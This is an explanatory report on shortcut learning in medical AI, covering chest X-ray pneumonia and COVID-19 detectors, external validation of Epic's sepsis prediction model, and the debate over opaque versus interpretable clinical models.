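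The model trained on images from both hospitals had by far the best internal score, but not because it was better at reading lungs. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a model could raise its combined score a lot by recognising which hospital an image came from.

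A program could ignore the lungs and still score well by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. If someone picks one image with pneumonia and one without, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH about 73% of the time, and the program ranks these pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so the program has to guess and gets about half right. Its AUC, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, is therefore about 0.73 + 0.13, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a program and measured 0.861.

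The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But removing the tokens would not have solved the problem. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

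Restricting a model to one hospital might not help either. Another network identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

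Zech and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the pneumonia models used the hospital as a shortcut, since the earlier evidence did not prove it. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When they raised Mount Sinai's rate to 9.9% and cut NIH's to 0.1%, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The size of the fall is uncertain because the intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap, but the internal gain is clear and did not carry over to Indiana.

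### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many researchers built models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models the same way and audited them. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021.

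The first dataset combined 408 positive images, mostly cut from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. All the images in the second dataset came from one region of Spain, which should have made it fairer, but its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images still came from separate collections, which hospitals had recorded in different years.

DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUC fell from 0.992 on internal images to 0.76 on external ones for models trained on one dataset, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for models trained on the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the models lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so different definitions of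 a positive case did not explain it.

To find out what the models relied on, the researchers made heat maps, also called saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it influenced the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of images. Next, the researchers trained other networks to redraw negative images to look like positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, where the disease shows, but also the markers and borders.

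Finally, the researchers edited images by hand. In one pair, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. For the positive image it fell only slightly, from above 99.9% to about 99%, so the marker was not the only cue. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the estimate. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the markers, and almost none of these swaps had as large an effect.

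In the Physics World interview *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that changing a network's design had made little difference, but better data had made a large one. He and DeGrave advised that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images.

### Why the test score did not reveal the shortcut

A toy model shows why held-out images from the same collections cannot expose this kind of fault. Let D be 1 if an image shows signs of disease and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be 1 if it carries a certain marker and 0 if it doesn't. The model's output is aD + bS. If every diseased patient in the data has the marker and nobody else does, D and S are always equal, so the output is (a + b)D, and any a and b that add up to 1 give a perfect score. With a = 1 and b = 0 the model detects disease, and with a = 0 and b = 1 it detects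 the marker. The two give different answers only for patients with the disease or the marker but not both, and a test set from the same collections contains no such patients, however large it is.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The data do not favour any one of these models, so an arbitrary detail of training may decide which one is produced. In the asthma and pneumonia cases, by contrast, training favoured the shortcut because it improved the test score.

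One such detail is the random seed, a number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as its starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. On the standard test, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They then ran a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness, in this case heavily pixelated versions of the same images. Average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images.

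D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The models' AUCs varied little on the standard test but significantly more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the models gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new camera. The evidence from ten skin-disease models was weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of this, and the researchers called the result exploratory.

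### Whether better tests would have been enough

Most of the evidence so far came from the models' outputs. Zech and colleagues used images from other hospitals and changed the mix of cases. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps, but their most convincing results came from external data and edited images. A behavioural test could have found even the asthma rule. The researchers could have given a neural network each patient's record twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the predictions. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues reused had only 46 facts per patient, so they could have tested every fact this way. A defender of behavioural testing can fairly say that the developers chose poor tests. D'Amour and colleagues themselves recommend more testing, with a stress test for each behaviour that an application requires.

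Dividing up the existing test set is sometimes enough to reveal the problem. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a network reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. Patients with drains have usually been diagnosed already, so the lower figure is the one that matters in an emergency department.

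External data have a more serious weakness, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. Hospitals in every country use chest drains, so a model that relies on them could pass an external test. The asthma rule would have passed at any hospital that sent its asthma patients to intensive care. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from both familiar and new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both sets of hospitals, a model can use it to pass the external test. The external scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may therefore still overstate how well their models detected the disease.

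Edited images can separate a shortcut from the disease wherever the images come from, but someone has to decide what to edit, and the edit must change nothing else. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray. Radiologists judged about 93% of 800 edited images realistic. When the researchers tested several publicly available X-ray models on the edited images, adding one disease changed the models' predictions for all the others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for instance, changed the prediction for a hernia. The researchers concluded that all the models probably used one disease as a shortcut for another.

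Some of this effect may come from the editing tool. When the researchers used it to add other diseases, it also added an enlarged heart in at least 35% of images, so a model that reported one in those images would have been right. But training a model on both real and edited images improved its AUC for all six diseases tested on held-out NIH images, and for five of the six on Spanish images. For fluid in the lungs, AUC on the NIH images rose from 0.766 to 0.901. The training also introduced a new tendency to miss a disease when another was present, because the tool was set to add only one disease at a time.

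A tester can check almost any suspected shortcut without looking inside the model, but it is harder to know what to suspect. A reader of the rule-based system came across the asthma rule without looking for it. Nobody at Mount Sinai would have thought to test for reversed colours before seeing them. This is the best argument for inspection in these examples, but it holds only if people can correctly read the model or an explanation of it.

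### How far to trust a heat map

Heat maps are the most common way to try to explain an image model's output. DeGrave and colleagues made theirs with a method that gradually changes a comparison image into the image under study and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. The method requires access to the network's calculations, so it is a limited form of inspection.

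A heat map shows which pixels influenced the network's output, but not what the network detected in them. When the map highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to the way the hospital processes its images, which a doctor could mistake for a sign that it has found disease. Zech and colleagues had shown that most regions of an X-ray contain enough information to identify the hospital. They described the available methods, including heat maps, as inexact.

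Some saliency maps may reveal little about the network. Barez and colleagues point to a long-running debate about these maps. In the best-known test, published in 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some mapping methods then produced very different maps, as they should, but others produced nearly the same ones. Those methods were mostly tracing outlines in the image, so their maps could look convincing even for a network that had learned nothing.

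DeGrave and colleagues argued that explanations should be required before hospitals use such models, though whether doctors need explanations is disputed. Their own study supports a more modest use of explanations, which is to suggest shortcuts that researchers can then test for. The maps suggested that side markers mattered, and the edited images confirmed it. Without that confirmation, the maps would have been weak evidence of a shortcut. Nor could a map that highlighted only the lungs have done much to rule one out.

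### Looking for shortcuts inside newer models

Researchers have so far learned much more about shortcuts from models' outputs than from their internals. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for the components that carry out a shortcut in chest X-ray models. It reports finding no earlier study that had identified such components in a medical vision transformer, a common type of image model.

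Pedersen and colleagues examined MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical reports, by attaching 17 probes to successive stages of its image network. For pneumothorax on NIH images, the final probe reached an AUC of 0.840 on images with chest drains and 0.812 on those without. The probes' confidence on images with and without the disease diverged only in the later stages, where earlier work had found that networks pick up small local cues such as an artificial red square. Pedersen and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was using drains as a shortcut, although a network that detected the collapsed lung might show the same pattern. The drain labels were also unreliable, as three of the five images they checked by eye were labelled "no drain" but contained one.

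A model can also encode a cue without depending on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviews a comparison of 20 models that analyse microscope images of tissue from 34 medical centres. Internally, several models grouped the images more by medical centre than by biology. But in another experiment, a researcher removed most of the hospital information from one such model's features. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the model had hardly relied on the hospital information to recognise disease.

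*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a way to search for shortcuts that nobody has named in advance. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 12,288 features of an X-ray model, they kept the 120 that best separated images with and without pneumothorax. They then asked a language model to rate how spurious each feature was, without giving it any labels for drains. They tried one version that asked specifically about tubes and drains, and another that asked only whether a feature marked something that was not itself evidence of the disease. The second is closer to the problem of a hospital that doesn't know what to look for. The method relies on the language model to recognise what each feature represents, so a tester would still need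 edited images or a divided test set to confirm its findings.

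## A hospital sepsis alarm: the developer's score and an outside test

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model when University of Michigan researchers reported in 2021 that it performed much worse than its developer had said. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three US hospital deaths. Early antibiotics and fluids reduce the risk of death, so a few hours' warning could save lives.

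### How the model came into use

The developer, Epic Systems, sells electronic records software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. It built the sepsis model from the records of three health systems. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the model's inputs as demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The first version was a logistic regression, the readable kind of model that the pneumonia researchers chose in the 1990s, but Epic kept the formula proprietary.

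Every 15 or 20 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. The score has no effect until a hospital sets an alarm threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, chose 6, so a score of 6 or higher set off an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases of sepsis but adds to the alert burden, the number of alerts staff must handle. If most alerts are false, staff may start to ignore them.

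Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, measured 0.73 at five Colorado hospitals, compared with 0.62 for the warning score already in use there. But the model's score typically didn't reach 5 until seven hours after staff had first taken blood for a lactate test, which is often part of a sepsis work-up. The delay may be partly because the model did not run in those hospitals' emergency departments.

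### The test at Michigan Medicine

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) wrote in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that nobody had adequately evaluated the model despite its widespread use. They compared its scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The AUC was 0.63, and its entire 95% confidence interval (0.62 to 0.64) was far below Epic's range.

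At the threshold of 6, the model set off alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model therefore caught 843 of 2,552 cases, or 33%. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Picking 6,971 stays at random would have caught about 463 cases, so the model did better than chance. As in the railway example, plain accuracy would have been misleading, because the model was correct for about 80% of stays, while a program that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 93%.

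The figure of eight patients per case applies when staff respond only to a patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported the researchers' finding that staff would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case if they reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

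Many of the correct alerts also gave doctors no new information. Only 183 of the 843 were for patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. Those 183 were about one in 38 of all patients with an alert.

### Why the two sets of figures differed

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, did not think Epic had made a mistake in its own analysis. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. Billing practices vary between hospitals, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team instead used criteria close to those of US health agencies.

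The definition of sepsis alone can change the score considerably. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of Epic's model by applying three common definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Depending on the definition, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94.

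The model's accuracy also depends on the hospital, as it did for the X-ray models. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the original model at four health systems under a single definition of sepsis, and its AUC still varied from 0.65 to 0.84. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier comparison in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies of the model and found an average AUC of 0.65. Chance could explain almost none of the variation between sites, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

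### When the prediction is scored

A model that runs throughout a hospital stay produces many scores for each patient, and evaluators have to decide which ones count. Suppose the alarm threshold is 6 and a patient scores 4 on arrival. An hour later, a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The score then rises to 9, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, and by evening the score is 30. An evaluator who uses the highest score from the stay records a success, as does one who counts only scores from before the patient met the criteria, but one who counts only scores from before the doctor acted records a miss.

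In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) made these three comparisons for the original model on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign that a clinician had recognised the problem.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
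|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the clinician acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, alerts were correct about as often as picking patients at random would have been. The middle row uses the usual test for such models, but in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had acted before the criteria were met.

Researchers call this problem label leakage, because the model's inputs include information that depends on the answer. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data reflected clinicians' suspicions of sepsis. A patient doesn't usually receive antibiotics or a blood culture until somebody is worried, and antibiotics were among the model's predictors.

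Leakage may not explain the whole fall, because prediction is harder for any model early in a stay, when less information is available. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger fall, from 0.62 to 0.47, is consistent with some reliance on clinicians' behaviour, but much of the decline might have happened without that reliance.

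### Epic's reply

Epic told MedCity News (2021) that the first Michigan study had left out the analysis and fine-tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. It also objected that the study's alarm threshold of 6 was low, which would produce more false positives. However, 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

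Epic also argued that the model helped patients, citing a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to lower mortality among sepsis patients. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of sepsis-related death fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases. That would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if the alerts saved nobody.

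A randomised trial avoids this problem. MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care with a sepsis early warning system that alerted both doctors and pharmacists. Patients whose alerts were visible received antibiotics faster than those whose alerts were hidden. Yasir Tarabichi, one of the researchers, argued that studies of the score in isolation do not reflect how hospitals use it. This is a fair objection to judging the alarm by AUC alone, since a mediocre score may still be useful if a pharmacist follows up its alerts. But it does not support the developer's accuracy figures, and a hospital with a different routine could not assume the same benefit.

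### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that company documents now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires both organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. The new model combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

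Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at the same four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own records. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. When the researchers counted only scores produced before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

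The alarm threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could miss many more cases than it expected. Even at thresholds chosen for each site, only 13% to 26% of patients with alerts developed sepsis. The 60% also doesn't cover every sepsis case, because the researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and to exclude patients who had already met the criteria by then. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of the original total.

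Some of the improvement may come from how researchers define sepsis. Computer versions of Sepsis-3 infer a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so they never count a patient whose sepsis every doctor missed. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, it can also help the patient meet the definition, and the alert is then scored as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge both problems, though sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced.

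Dutta and colleagues avoided the second problem by running the model silently, without showing its scores to staff. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when they dropped scores made after orders for cultures or antibiotics. This is limited evidence, because their version of Sepsis-3 dates the onset from the culture or antibiotics, which left few such scores to drop. In a harder test, they counted only scores made before the first lactate order, and the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. That is still far above the 0.47 Kamran and colleagues found for the old model, though the two studies defined sepsis differently.

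*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. With one score per patient, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. For patients with sepsis, that score was the highest in the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alarms did not count. For the others, it was the highest of the whole stay, but half of them stayed less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

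The researchers then checked the model hour by hour for whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as some hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced useful later alerts.

The other two teams also scored individual predictions and obtained higher AUCs, between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within 12 hours or less. Their models were trained locally, which may have helped. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay, which kept their model's score from rising simply because most sepsis appears early.

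Epic now advises customers to validate and customise such models themselves, according to a company statement reported by Vaidya, a health care journalist. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### What local testing could find, and what needed access

The Michigan researchers found the missed cases, false alarms and late warnings by comparing the model's scores with patient records. Any hospital with the model could do the same, and could run it silently first so that no patient's care depended on the result. Smaller hospitals would struggle to measure its accuracy precisely. If 3% of stays involve sepsis, a hospital needs about 1,700 stays to collect 50 cases. If the model caught 30 of them, its measured detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%.

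Epic said that its full formula and inputs were available to hospital administrators. Someone who saw antibiotics among the inputs could have asked, before any patient was involved, whether the model was predicting sepsis or detecting that a doctor had begun to treat it. Kamran and colleagues could only hypothesise that this predictor was part of the cause. With the weights, a researcher could remove its contribution, recalculate every score and measure the difference.

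Reading the formula would not have been enough, however. A lactate result measures the patient's body, but it exists only because somebody ordered the test, and only the times in the records show how often that order came before the alert. A hospital would also have needed the developer's account of the training data to learn that Epic had trained the model on billing codes, because the weights do not show this.

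The second version is more accurate but harder to read. It uses 66 features spread across many trees, so it has no single weight on antibiotics to look up. Local training also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a good test result or a careful inspection at one hospital may not apply to the version at another.

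## The argument for accepting opaque medical AI on its record of accuracy

A hospital may have to choose between a model its staff can understand and a more accurate one they can't. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that in medicine the more accurate model is usually the better choice, provided someone has tested it on the exact task the hospital would use it for. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have since defended, amended and attacked this argument. Much of the dispute is about what a record of accuracy must include.

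### London's premises

London's first premise is that doctors can rarely explain their decisions the way a structural engineer can, because they know much less about the causes they are dealing with. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. People who want AI to explain its advice often have in mind an expert like the engineer, who knows which forces act on a bridge, can calculate how a design will bear them, and can tell a client why one beam must be thicker than another.

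The second premise is that medical theories are often wrong and that trusting them has harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the disease less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

London adds that doctors' own judgement is opaque. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in trials, so a doctor adjusts for age, other illnesses and much else, and may not be able to explain how. Two equally qualified doctors might adjust differently.

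The last premise is that accuracy affects health. A less accurate test misses more disease or sends more healthy people for needless procedures. London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler models, without assurance of a benefit that offsets these harms, is "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, later applied the phrase to blanket preferences for accuracy.

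London attached conditions to this conclusion. Regulators should approve a model only for named tasks, much as they approve a drug for named conditions. Developers should test it on several datasets that reflect different real settings and find out where it becomes inaccurate. They should then compare it with usual care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it after release. A good score on one held-out test set would do very little to meet these requirements.

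London also warned that a readable model can mislead, because readers may mistake an association for a cause. One model linked a negative cocaine test in a patient's record to a higher chance of returning to hospital. A doctor can't learn from this link how to keep the patient out of hospital. London similarly thought the mistake with the asthma rule would have been to use it for the wrong decision, though the researchers noticed the danger only because they could read the rule.

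### When a doctor may believe the output

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the theory that a doctor may believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a reliable AI system calculates a dose of chemotherapy, medical staff have good reason to think the dose is right even though nobody can follow the calculation. According to the theory, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that has so far been right by luck.

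Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence for reliability, which come from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers verify the system against problems with known solutions and validate it against experimental data.
- They analyse its robustness, to learn whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a simplification in it.
- They consider which methods have succeeded or failed in the past.
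- Experts judge the system and its results.

They argue that inspecting the algorithm would not settle whether to trust it. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a real problem for explanations that come from a separate program, but much less of one for a model that people can read directly, such as the pneumonia risk score with its editable curves, because it doesn't need a second program to explain it.

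Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that Durán and Jongsma seem inconsistent, because they say that reliability doesn't require transparency but elsewhere in the same article call transparency necessary for it. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma restated that nobody has to look inside the algorithm, and added that their list of indicators can be extended and has no fixed ranking. This makes the theory flexible, but it gives a hospital no way to tell when it has enough evidence.

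Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, accepts that it is unsettled how much weight each indicator should carry and what to do when indicators conflict, but is clearer that a high test score can be insufficient. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the faces. Durán argues that the result still gives nobody a reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions and the network used only faces.

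Durán therefore asks for three types of evidence: technical performance, including accuracy; a connection to established science and expert knowledge; and scrutiny by other people through debate and replication. London's examples somewhat weaken the case for requiring the second type, since aspirin relieved pain for decades without an accepted explanation. The outcome that people checked better distinguishes aspirin from Wu and Zhang's network. Patients who took aspirin had less pain, which was the benefit they wanted, whereas Wu and Zhang checked only whether the network's outputs matched their labels.

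A system's reliability may also vary from place to place. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis.

Durán and Jongsma stress that even a reliable output justifies only a belief, and a doctor still has to decide what to do. Suppose an algorithm correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups would say they were putting safety first. Véliz and colleagues point out that an opaque system may already have made such a choice. If it recommends chemotherapy, neither doctor nor patient can see whether it put a longer life ahead of less pain. Durán and Jongsma want such systems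 to rank several suitable treatments instead of naming one.

### Explanations added afterwards

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that attaching an explanation to an opaque model, as some developers hope to do, adds little. They distinguish interpretable AI, whose workings people can understand directly, from explainable AI, in which a second, simpler model imitates the opaque one. The simpler model learns from the opaque model's predictions, not from the original data, and the opaque model still makes the decisions. Users get what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the system works.

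Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a quite different explanation, which a doctor may be unable to interpret. A neat explanation can also make users overconfident. If regulators required explanations, developers would have to avoid models too complex to imitate well, and patients might get less accurate results. Babic and colleagues do think imitations can help researchers form hypotheses to test, as the heat maps did for COVID-19 detectors.

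Rudin (2018) shares much of this criticism in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and if it always agreed, nobody would need the original. An explanation may also produce the same outputs as the model but compute them differently. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple imitation of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The imitation depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

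Babic and colleagues would mostly keep the opaque models and run more clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, while Rudin would replace the models with readable ones. Babic and colleagues agree with Rudin about some decisions where fairness matters, such as which patients get scarce dialysis machines. In those cases they would accept a less accurate model so that everyone could see the rules in advance.

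### Readable models that do as well

London's argument matters most when a readable model is less accurate than an opaque one. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or a test result, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model of three rules, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida data. The model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are

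- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the Florida data, the two had similar rates of correct and false predictions. CORELS finds its rules by minimising

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when this cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

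Short models also leave less room for human mistakes. If staff have a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 factors, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three factors, it is about 3%.

Being able to interpret a model can even make it more accurate. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Interpreting the results helped the team find problems in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

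Rudin suggests why good readable models might exist in many fields. A limited dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which together are called the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. A simple model isn't guaranteed, though, and finding one may take a lot of computing and expertise.

The case is harder to make for images, because a short list of rules about pixels would mean nothing to a person. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the head or throat, with stored examples. It was about as accurate as the opaque network it was based on. Babic and colleagues still expect that requiring simpler models would reduce accuracy in image recognition and genetics. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) cites several studies that found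 no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Whether simpler models are less accurate seems to vary by task, so somebody has to compare them with opaque models each time.

Rudin proposes two rules that would require comparing opaque models with readable ones. The stricter rule would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performed equally well. The weaker rule would make anyone introducing an opaque model report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. Neither rule conflicts with London's objection to less accurate models. Under the weaker rule, a hospital could see how much accuracy it gained from a sepsis model that its staff could not read.

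### Accurate models in doctors' hands

Hatherley and colleagues accept that medicine uses many treatments nobody understands, and they don't want to ban opaque AI. Their main objection is that a more accurate model does not necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors decide what to do with its output. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, and more often when they find it opaque.

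A less accurate model could help more patients than a more accurate one if doctors act on its flags more often. Suppose doctors miss 30 of every 100 cancers, and an opaque model flags 24 of those 30 while a readable one flags 20. If doctors act on half of the opaque model's flags, they find 12 more cancers. If they act on three quarters of the readable model's flags, they find 15 more. A full comparison would also have to count false alarms.

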